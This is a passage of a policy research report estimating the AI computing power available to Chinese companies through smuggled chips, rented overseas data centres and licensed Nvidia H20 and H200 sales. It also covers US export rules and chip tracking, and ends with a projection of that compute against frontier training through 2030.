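The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives nearly 120,000 chips. Some buyers import chips themselves, and Epoch AI's median assumption is that sellers handle 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 145,000.

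A few very large sellers raise the simulated total. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking H20 sales. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on diverted shipments. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and an average of two draws includes one of those values more often than a single draw does. Averaging also narrows the range from ninefold to less than sixfold. Some of this narrowing may be unwarranted, because the two estimates rely on some of the same cases and could be wrong in the same direction.

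### Why smuggled compute tripled in 2025

Two other groups have published estimates. The earliest appeared in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI based its model of the resale market on CNAS's method. Because the three estimates are so closely related, their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

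| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total through 2025, H100e | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

All the ranges are wide. For 2024, CNAS's runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips.

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in H100e because the groups disagree about which chips people smuggled. CNAS assumed about a third of the chips in 2024 were A100s, which are worth 0.32 H100e each, while Epoch AI puts the share of older chips at about 17%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes Blackwell chips made up roughly half of the total, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. Its evidence includes the Supermicro indictment, which describes diverted B200s, and the Financial Times's finding that the B200 had become the most sought-after chip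 on the Chinese grey market.

ChinaTalk's total is also slightly inconsistent because it counts each of CNAS's chips, including the A100s, as one H100e. With CNAS's own mix of chips, the total would be about 415,000 H100e.

According to Epoch AI's figures, smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025. The number of chips grew 1.66-fold, and the average chip's performance grew 1.82-fold, from 0.94 to 1.71 H100e. Better chips therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Smugglers got this improvement automatically when Nvidia moved production to Blackwell.

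The number of smuggled chips also grew for a temporary reason. When Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, buyers who lost that legal source had more reason to buy illegally. Licensed sales may weaken that incentive.

### Smuggling in 2026

If smugglers had moved the same number of chips in 2026 as in 2025, but all of them had been Blackwells, the compute would have risen from 480,000 to 700,000 H100e. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the flow might instead decline, because investigators had just disrupted several large operations.

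Later evidence points to continued large-scale smuggling. In *Covert Compute*, for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to show that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September. In *No Red Flags*, for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. OpenAI's fleet used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100e, twice Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025. An older mix of chips would give a lower figure.

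If Epoch AI's median is the starting point, smugglers would have added almost 700,000 H100e in 2026. But Epoch's upper estimate for 2025 is already 1.6 million, so part of that increase could be earlier smuggling not counted in the median.

Nanos and colleagues also found traces in public trade statistics. Taiwan, a major exporter of servers, records where it ships goods, while China records where the goods were made. When a server travels from Taiwan to China through another country, only China's figures count it as trade between the two. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

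Much of this trade could be legal, since ordinary servers fall under the same customs code, but prices help distinguish them from AI servers. Some flows average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, a price that Nanos and colleagues consider possible only for AI hardware, and that average rose sharply in 2026. They estimate that suspicious shipments that year were worth at least about $11 billion, and that many were direct imports into China. If all of this money paid for AI chips that reached China, it would have bought 620,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, or 480,000 at the resale prices that the Financial Times found.

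Press figures for the value of the trade are of the same order of magnitude. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary republished from Fortune, values the restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese possession at $10 billion. It also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. The Information links an executive at Megaspeed to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's Megaspeed estimate, that would be about 450,000 H100e, four times the amount Epoch AI counted as missing. However, some of those chips may have stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers remotely, in which case they count as rented compute.

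A reasonable estimate for 2026 is therefore 500,000 to 700,000 H100e. The midpoint of 600,000 would still be a large flow, but it is 1.25 times Epoch AI's figure for 2025 rather than another tripling. Adding it to the earlier 660,000 would bring the stock of smuggled compute to about 1.26 million H100e.

The strongest enforcement came too late to affect most of the year. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Morrison Foerster says the 19 November rule on remote access also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean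 press report that Nanos and colleagues cite.

These steps could reduce smuggling sharply in 2027, or sellers could find other suppliers, as they did after earlier crackdowns. Either way, smuggling does not look able to keep pace with frontier training compute. Even allowing for the falling price of compute, the trade would have to grow from $11 billion in 2026 to almost $90 billion in 2030 for smuggled computing power to increase 2.5-fold a year, as fast as that of chips sold worldwide. That is more than twice the $40 billion of smuggled memory that Epoch AI judged implausible for 2028.

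If buyers kept spending $11 billion a year, better chips alone would raise the compute they got about 1.5-fold each year. A sensible central range for 2027 to 2030 is that the amount of compute smuggled in each year stays flat or grows up to 1.5-fold annually, but it would fall by half or more if the new enforcement works. Chips already in China would remain there even if smuggling stopped.

### How much Chinese companies rent

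Rented compute is even harder to count because no chips enter China and the companies that know the amounts keep them private. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none gave a figure.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e abroad. The upper limit starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds leaves 16 million, excluding compute reserved for American frontier labs leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million that anyone could rent commercially. Chinese companies would reach the upper limit only if they rented all of it. The lower limit comes from deals that journalists and companies have made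 public, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to this lower limit.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million is just above the lower limit. ChinaTalk adds up ranges for Chinese companies' known projects in Southeast Asia, America, Europe and elsewhere, then multiplies the total by a factor chosen by judgement to allow for undiscovered deals.

The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where the American company Oracle supplies computing to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. Early in 2026, analysts expected the two companies' largest joint cluster to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by that summer. Measured by 8-bit speed, this would be around 625,000 H100e, three fifths of ChinaTalk's total for all rented compute and almost eight times the compute of Huawei's campus at Horinger.

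Other Chinese companies have similar but smaller arrangements. ChinaTalk's count includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba across Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk also cites Wall Street Journal reporting on another ByteDance project, with Aolani Cloud.

The main forecast for rented compute comes from an Institute for Progress study, the source of a widely repeated South China Morning Post report from October 2026. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site that summarised the report, the institute expects rented compute to grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It expects China's total, including rentals, to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of the total.

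These totals are higher than ChinaTalk's 2.8 million for the start of 2026, but they fit the other evidence on supply. Without rentals, the institute's figure for 2026 is 3.6 million H100e inside China. ChinaTalk's starting stock of 1.8 million and Chinese production of about 1.1 million in 2026 add up to 2.9 million. Smuggled and newly licensed chips would have to supply the remaining 700,000, a number close to the estimate for smuggling alone.

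The same forecast implies about 3.1 million H100e of Chinese-designed chips and 2.9 million H100e of American-designed chips inside China by the end of 2027. Between the two dates, compute inside China would grow about 1.7-fold and rented compute 2.8-fold.

The yearly growth rate of rented compute depends on the date of the 1 million figure. If it refers to the end of 2026, rented compute would grow 2.8-fold in one year. If it is ChinaTalk's estimate for the start of 2026, the growth would be spread over two years and average 1.65-fold a year.

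### Why rentals could keep pace with the world's supply

Chinese companies that rent computing abroad don't have to hide smuggled chips or depend on Chinese factories, which lack memory. They can use whatever the world's cloud providers install, including Blackwell chips that American exporters may not sell to China, and later Nvidia's Rubin chips. King points out that H200 licences reportedly limit each Chinese buyer to 75,000 chips, while no comparable cap applied to renting. If Chinese customers kept a constant share of the world's compute, their rented compute would grow as fast as the world's stock, about 2.7-fold in 2026 and close to 2.5-fold a year after that.

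The Institute for Progress expects slower growth than this. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million H100e was about 5% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have bought about 136 million H100e by the end of 2027, and 2.8 million would be only 2% of that. A 5% share would be about 7 million.

Competition may explain part of the difference, because Chinese customers have to outbid the leading American labs or accept what they leave.

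The growth rate of the world's supply is therefore an upper estimate for rented compute. Even at that rate, rented compute would keep pace with frontier training compute only if the frontier's growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year. If the frontier grew fourfold a year, rented compute would shrink relative to it by more than a third each year.

### Whether distance or data rules prevent training

A reader of ChinaTalk's article disputed its claim that latency, or signal delay, prevents large training runs on rented chips, and said that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle.

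Chinese developers can train and run models in data centers abroad despite the distance, because the training data and the finished model are small enough to send between countries and the delay in signals is short. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 used more than 35 trillion tokens of training data. At roughly four bytes each, that is 140 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line could carry in about 31 hours. The trained model, with 1.6 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, would take about 43 minutes to return. For inference, signals cross the South China Sea and back in tens of milliseconds, while a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer.

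China's data rules constrain some uses of computing abroad much more than others. The government requires a security assessment before a company can send large amounts of personal information or "important data" out of the country. This is a serious obstacle for a recommendation system that learns from the behaviour of Chinese users, or for an assistant that handles their private documents.

Rules that keep Chinese user data in the country matter less for the first stage of training a language model, which relies mostly on public text and code. A developer could do that stage in Malaysia, bring the model back to China, and use Chinese user data for the later stages on chips there. The rules would then affect where a company does each stage, but would not stop it from training a large model.

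A better reason for caution is that access to foreign computing might end during a training run. A 100-day run that started on 19 November would not have finished before the new rule's 90-day grace period ended. A company that expects such rules has good reason to keep its most important work at home, even if the foreign chips are better.

### Cutting off rented compute by law

The legal position changed within a few months. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. In November, BIS (2026) announced the new rule, which it said was meant to prevent companies from getting around export restrictions through data centres "in third countries".

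The rule works by restricting the supply of hardware and does not let Washington switch off chips in Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster, existing operators that fail to obtain a licence in time "face future export restrictions". An operator that needs more Nvidia chips cannot easily accept that penalty, but one with no plans to expand might. The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has, so it cannot import chips for other customers and then freely rent them to a Chinese company.

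Small rentals cannot fill the gap. The threshold of about 760 H100s applies to each data centre as a whole and to groups of data centres that share work over a network. To rent a million H100e while staying below it, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected data centres, none large enough for a frontier training run.

An exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which videos a TikTok user sees, may still let ByteDance keep some of its foreign compute for that purpose. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, and a rule about exports and data centres in third countries does not clearly cover this.

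The Remote Access Security Act would deal with the problem more directly. US export-control law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and the bill would let the Commerce Department also control remote use of restricted chips. The House passed it in January 2026, but on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Until it becomes law, the restrictions on rented compute depend on a regulation that the administration can change. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable.

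Some data-centre companies with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans for such projects, according to reports cited by Nanos and colleagues. If BIS enforces the rule and grants few licences, rented compute could fall from about a million H100e to a few hundred thousand during 2027. If enforcement is weak, rented compute could still reach the 2.8 million H100e that the Institute for Progress forecast before the rule, on the assumption that renting would remain legal.

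The government could also allow renting under supervision. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, President Trump agrees to let Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers. The companies would still have the compute, but it would no longer be ungoverned if the providers checked who was using it and for what.

Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States enforced its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, it would have 12 times as much installed compute in 2027 as Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. Without these measures, smuggled chips, remote access and licensed H200s would therefore provide about half of the compute available to Chinese companies that year.

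In the same model, domestic production matters more by 2030. With strict enforcement, the American lead is 17-fold if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly and 5-fold if it expands quickly. Under the more permissive policy, the lead is 5-fold with slow expansion and 3-fold with fast expansion.

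## What licensed sales of the H20 and H200 add

Licensed sales added only about 80,000 H100e to the compute inside China in 2026, even though the US Commerce Department had approved the export of almost 880,000 chips by May. The Chinese government kept most of them out of the mainland.

### The H20 returns to few buyers

The US administration halted Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025, then assured the company in July that it could resume shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August it agreed to issue licences in exchange for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

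By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The agency cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025. At an illustrative $12,000 a chip, that would be some 4,000 chips, or about 600 H100e.

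Almost all of the 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's count therefore arrived before sales stopped in April 2025. They provide as much compute as about 224,000 H200s (0.22 million H100e), which is an eighth of the compute inside China at the start of 2026.

### The opening to the H200

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The government collects this money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on their way to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

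The Commerce Department followed with a formal rule on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had applied a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless the applicant gave them a strong reason to grant it. They now review each application on its merits (Crosley, 2026, *The H200 Paradox*). The rule covers the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, and limits exports of each product to China to half of what American customers have bought.

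Many in Congress objected. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to tighten licensing of such exports, against the wishes of the White House. Crosley writes that the bill would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for two years.

On 24 February, Commerce Department official David Peters told the same committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Crosley says 400,000 chips had been approved by then and blames the State Department for the delay. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese officials had also begun to hold H200s at the border.

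### Approvals equal to a year of Huawei's output

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the Commerce Department had kept confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the department had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868, across 21 applications, from a summary dated 11 May. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

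If all of these were H200s, full delivery would add 0.88 million H100e. That is as much as Huawei's output for 2026 and about half of the compute inside China at the start of the year. AMD's MI325X is faster, at about 1.3 H100e, so the total would rise to 0.91 million if a tenth of the chips were MI325Xs. The 3.4 million chips in the applications would have added nearly twice the compute China had at the start of the year.

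The approved H200s are attractive mainly for training and would matter less for inference. An H200 reads about 4.8 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 4 for an H20, so the H20s already in China have some 40% more total memory bandwidth than 880,000 H200s would.

Licensed sales would also help Chinese companies concentrate their compute. The US Commerce Department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent's allowance alone is larger than the 128,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese developers together had set aside for training at the start of 2026. The chips would also have mature software and differ little from one another, so one company could put them into a single cluster.

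### How many H200s reached China

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

Chinese officials then told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should give Chinese processors priority for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) summarises a July report in The Information that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, and a few other companies were expecting similar shipments, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Most of the chips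 that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) notes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Nvidia's accounts provide a second way to estimate the number of chips sold. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Dividing this by the price per chip gives the number sold, but the price is uncertain. A Chinese university bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $62,000 per card, which would imply 38,000 chips. This estimate is too low, because the university bought from a dealer during a severe shortage and Nvidia's own price is surely much lower.

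The prices of a year earlier are a better guide. A server with eight H200s then cost about 2 million yuan in China, a third of what sellers asked in October 2026. That is about $36,000 per chip, including the rest of the server and the seller's margin. If the chip alone costs $25,000 to $35,000, $2.4 billion buys 69,000 to 96,000 H200s.

This fits the reports of individual deliveries, since eight companies with 10,000 chips each would have 80,000. About 80,000 H100e is therefore a reasonable estimate of what reached the mainland under licence in 2026, less than a tenth of what Washington had approved. The main uncertainty is how many of the chips sold that quarter had moved on from Hong Kong to the mainland.

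### The chips in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at the same prices 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion to $21 billion, at least six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Both figures can be right if Nvidia or its partners still own most of the chips and have not booked them as sales. The chips must also have arrived after Kessler's statement in July, which covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

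If the number is right, the Chinese government could increase the country's compute by 600,000 H100e with a single decision. The chips would still need buildings and about 660 megawatts of electricity, assuming the 1.1 kilowatts per H100e that OpenAI's fleet used at the end of 2025. That is roughly four times as much power as Huawei's campus at Horinger uses. But this one-off gain, added to the roughly 3.6 million H100e inside China at the end of 2026, would offset about six weeks of fourfold yearly growth in frontier training compute.

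Kress announced on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped sending licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. Reuters notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) points out that China had already been refusing most deliveries, so Nvidia may have lost little business.

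Trump has since suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once the company has something better, according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). Those sales would come in the last months of Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, or after it. A Blackwell B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, so approvals for the same number of chips as in 2026 would total 2.2 million H100e. Trump's remark is not a commitment, and the Chinese government would again have to agree to the sales.

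Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics card may matter more than the H200 in the near term. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of these cards, which comply with US export limits, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Assuming each card has the same 8-bit speed as an H20, the order would equal about 450,000 H100e, more than five times the H200s delivered in 2026. However, companies can cancel orders, as some did with the H20's successors in 2025. The cards are also poorly suited to large training runs because they lack the fast links that Nvidia builds into its data-centre chips.

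### A forecast that licensed chips would dominate

Early in 2026, the AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that licensed H200s would make up about 60% of the compute China acquired that year. Huawei's domestic chips would supply about 25%, and the rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally outside China. Grunewald put the total at 320,000 B300-equivalents, excluding rented compute, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The central figure is 0.8 to 1.15 million H100e, depending on how one converts a B300.

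| Source | Forecast, H100e | Estimate for 2026, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000–690,000 | 80,000 |
| Huawei | 200,000–290,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 120,000–170,000 | 600,000 |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | – | 220,000 |
| Total | 800,000–1,150,000 | 1,780,000 |

On these estimates, licensed chips supplied less than 5% of the new compute. Grunewald was right that Washington would be willing to sell, since the department approved more chips than the forecast required. The forecast failed because the Chinese government refused most of the chips. Few people expected this in December 2025, when Chinese companies were short of compute and the US had just reversed a ban that Chinese diplomats had protested for years.

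China nevertheless acquired more compute than in Grunewald's central forecast. Slower memory and stockpiled HBM let Huawei make far more chips than Chinese HBM alone would have allowed. Smuggling was also several times larger than forecast, although the smuggling estimate is the least certain in the table. The shortfall in licensed chips may have increased smuggling, because companies that could not import an H200 legally had to look for other sources.

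### The case against the sales

Critics of the sales calculate that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. The production estimates support this. If Huawei makes 1.4 to 1.8 million H100e in 2028 and still accounts for 80% of the total, national output that year will be about 1.8 to 2.2 million. Growth of 1.4- to 1.7-fold would then take it past three million in 2029, and the forecasts for Chinese memory imply faster growth than that.

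Three million was a plausible number, since companies applied to sell 3.4 million. But the department had approved only a quarter of that by May, and the Chinese government let in far fewer. The argument is right about what unlimited sales would do, but it has little bearing on sales that Chinese officials restrict.

Critics also argue that the H200 is not obsolete. IFP found that in December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven, still used mainly chips of the H200's generation. Developers have kept using earlier generations to train frontier models for about four years. Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024, so that pattern would keep it useful until about 2028, though newer chips need less electricity for the same work.

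Sales to China could also leave American customers with fewer chips. IFP argues that this happens when three conditions hold: the H200 needs the same scarce inputs as newer American chips, suppliers of those inputs have no spare capacity, and those inputs would otherwise go into chips for American customers. It finds that all three were very likely to hold in 2026, when some buyers offered twice the regular price to secure supply.

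The United States would lose little compute, however. Chip sales were on course to add about 33 million H100e worldwide in 2026, so 880,000 H200s would be less than 3% of the year's new compute. The same chips would raise the stock inside China by half. China's gain would therefore affect the ratio between the two countries far more than the American loss. If 600,000 H200s are really sitting in Hong Kong, the manufacturing capacity used to make them has so far helped neither country train models.

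Other objections concern the buyers. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that approving the H200 would conflict with the law on export controls, and cited a Justice Department description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications", according to Meeks's office. Inquisitr reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all received approvals and are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some buyers joined the list only after the department had cleared their licences. A listing doesn't show that a company would use these chips for military work, but US officials would struggle to find out whether it did once the chips were in China.

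### Whether sales hold Huawei back

Supporters argue that sales keep Chinese developers on American technology and deprive Huawei of revenue it could invest in better chips. Huang argued in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports.

Developers who write software for Nvidia's CUDA system have less reason to learn Huawei's CANN, report its faults or build tools for it, so CANN improves more slowly. But Chinese developers were already using Nvidia chips without the new licences. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. An export lawyer suggests that the training may have taken place in foreign data centres. Because so many smuggled and rented chips were available, 80,000 licensed ones could hardly affect which system developers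 preferred.

The US restrictions on rented compute could strengthen this argument. If Chinese developers lose access to foreign data centres in 2027, some will have to either move their training to Huawei's Ascend chips or buy licensed Nvidia chips, if those are available.

Supporters of the sales have a harder time showing that they reduce Huawei's revenue. Nvidia's sales reduce that revenue only if Huawei would otherwise have sold more chips or charged more for them. In 2026 the HBM shortage kept Huawei from making many more chips, and it raised its prices even while licensed H200s were arriving. Chinese buyers spent $2.4 billion on those H200s, equal to a fifth of the $12 billion that Huawei expected from its own AI processors that year.

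Full delivery might have had more effect. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, 880,000 H200s would cost $22 billion to $31 billion, at least about twice Huawei's expected revenue. With so many better chips on the market, Huawei might not have been able to raise its prices, and would have had less money to invest. The number of Ascends produced would still have changed little while memory supply limited production.

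Chinese purchasing policy weakens the argument further. Officials allow the H200 mainly for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and reserve inference for domestic products, so in effect they choose how much competition Huawei faces. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that domestic chips would take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market in 2026. The estimates in the table above give 93% without smuggled chips and about 62% with them.

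The House Select Committee on China (2025), which opposes the sales, argued in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM had kept Huawei from producing advanced chips at scale. It cited a report that the shortage was bad enough for the government to ration SMIC's capacity. Supporters and opponents of the sales both want to slow Huawei down, but the evidence for 2026 suggests that controls on memory held it back more than competition from Nvidia did, since HBM was what Huawei lacked.

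That could change later in the decade. If Chinese memory production grows as forecast after 2028, Huawei will need buyers for several million chips a year and could lose sales to an American competitor. By then the H200 will be old, so the question will be about licensing Blackwell or its successors.

### Whether licences reduce smuggling

A licensed chip adds less to China's compute if its buyer would otherwise have bought another one:

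net addition = licensed compute × (1 − share replacing domestic chips − share replacing smuggled chips)

While memory supply limits Chinese chip production, the share of licensed chips that replace domestic ones is close to zero, because any Ascend one customer gives up is bought by another. The share that replace smuggled chips could be much larger. If half of the 880,000 approved H200s had gone to companies that would otherwise have bought the same amount of smuggled compute, full delivery would have added 440,000 H100e instead of 880,000.

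Buyers switch between legal and black-market chips, as they did after the H20 ban. According to Tom's Hardware, some Chinese companies turned to the black market early in 2026 because Chinese officials were holding their legal H200s at the border. More American licences would not have removed that obstacle.

Prices suggest that licensed deliveries did little to satisfy demand in 2026. TNW (2026) reported that a smuggled server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $1 million in April. By the end of October, AsiaOne reported, sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan, or almost $3 million, for a Blackwell server and more than 6 million yuan for one with eight H200s. These are asking prices from one person, and the Blackwell servers in the two reports may not have been identical. Still, such a steep rise is hard to explain if legal chips were replacing smuggled ones in large numbers.

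The October quotes also imply that H200s and Blackwells are imperfect substitutes. Assuming eight chips per server, a buyer would pay about 750,000 yuan per H100e for H200s and about 1 million yuan for Blackwells. Buyers willing to pay a third more for the same 8-bit speed want something else Blackwell offers, such as larger memory or fast 4-bit arithmetic, so licensed H200 sales would not take them out of the illegal market.

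Licences can create new routes for smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says some of the intermediaries Nvidia proposed for its licensed sales may be smuggling fronts. AsiaOne reports that small quantities of H200s have moved from Hong Kong to the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, so people are now evading Chinese import controls as well as American export controls.

The 80,000 H200s delivered in 2026 replaced at most 80,000 H100e of smuggled compute, compared with the roughly 600,000 H100e that smugglers brought in. The case for using licences to reduce smuggling also weakens as enforcement improves. If officials can stop the smuggling anyway, licensed chips don't replace smuggled ones, and all of them add to China's total.

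### Whether tracking would make the chips governed

The January rule attaches conditions to each sale, but US officials have little ability to check whether buyers in China meet them. If Tencent sold part of its allowance to a military laboratory in another city, a location signal from the chips could reveal the move, provided that nobody had tampered with the signal.

Location tracking would not reveal what Tencent did with the chips in its own data centre, because a cluster that serves a chatbot and one that trains a frontier model can be in the same building. Licensed H200s are in China legally, so their location is little evidence of whether their buyers are breaking a limit on training. Tracking is much more useful against smuggling, because finding a chip in Shenzhen that was sold to a Malaysian company suggests that it was moved there illegally.

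To bring licensed chips under effective control, a license condition would have to limit how they operate. For example, a chip could stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed its permission, which the supplier could refuse to do if the buyer did not allow inspections. A chip could also have a mechanism that reports the size of a training run without exposing the data or the model. The H200s already delivered have neither feature. Nvidia could add some functions through software, but an owner with physical control of the chip could interfere with them in many ways.

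Washington could threaten to end supplies, which gave it some influence over buyers without any mechanism on the chip. That influence has shrunk since Nvidia stopped shipping, because a company that expects no more H200s has less to lose by breaking the conditions on the ones it has.

The Chinese government might also refuse chips with such controls. In 2025 it complained that the H20 was suspected of having tracking and remote shutdown functions, but Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Requiring controls strong enough to govern the chips could therefore end licensed sales and leave Chinese companies relying on hardware without those controls.

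Even perfect controls on licensed H200s would cover little of the compute in China. The 80,000 delivered in 2026 make up about 2% of the country's compute at the end of that year. If all 880,000 had arrived, they would have made up about a fifth, and Chinese developers could still have used the rest without American conditions.

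## Projecting the pool against the frontier through 2030

China's ungoverned compute will probably grow 1.4- to 1.8-fold a year from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030, counting only chips inside the country. Frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the pool will fall behind even if that growth slows by half. The pool's growth rates are an illustrative projection made for this report by combining the estimates for each source of supply, not a published forecast.

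Each year's stock follows from the one before:

stock at year's end = stock at year's start × (1 − retirement rate) + chips made in China + smuggled chips + licensed chips

For 2026, with 5% of the opening stock retired, this gives 1.8 × 0.95 + 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.08, or about 3.5 million H100e.

### The inputs

The table shows the flows in millions of H100e. All cases use the same figures for 2026, since the year is almost over.

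| Flow | Case | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | Low | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| | Middle | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 9.4 |
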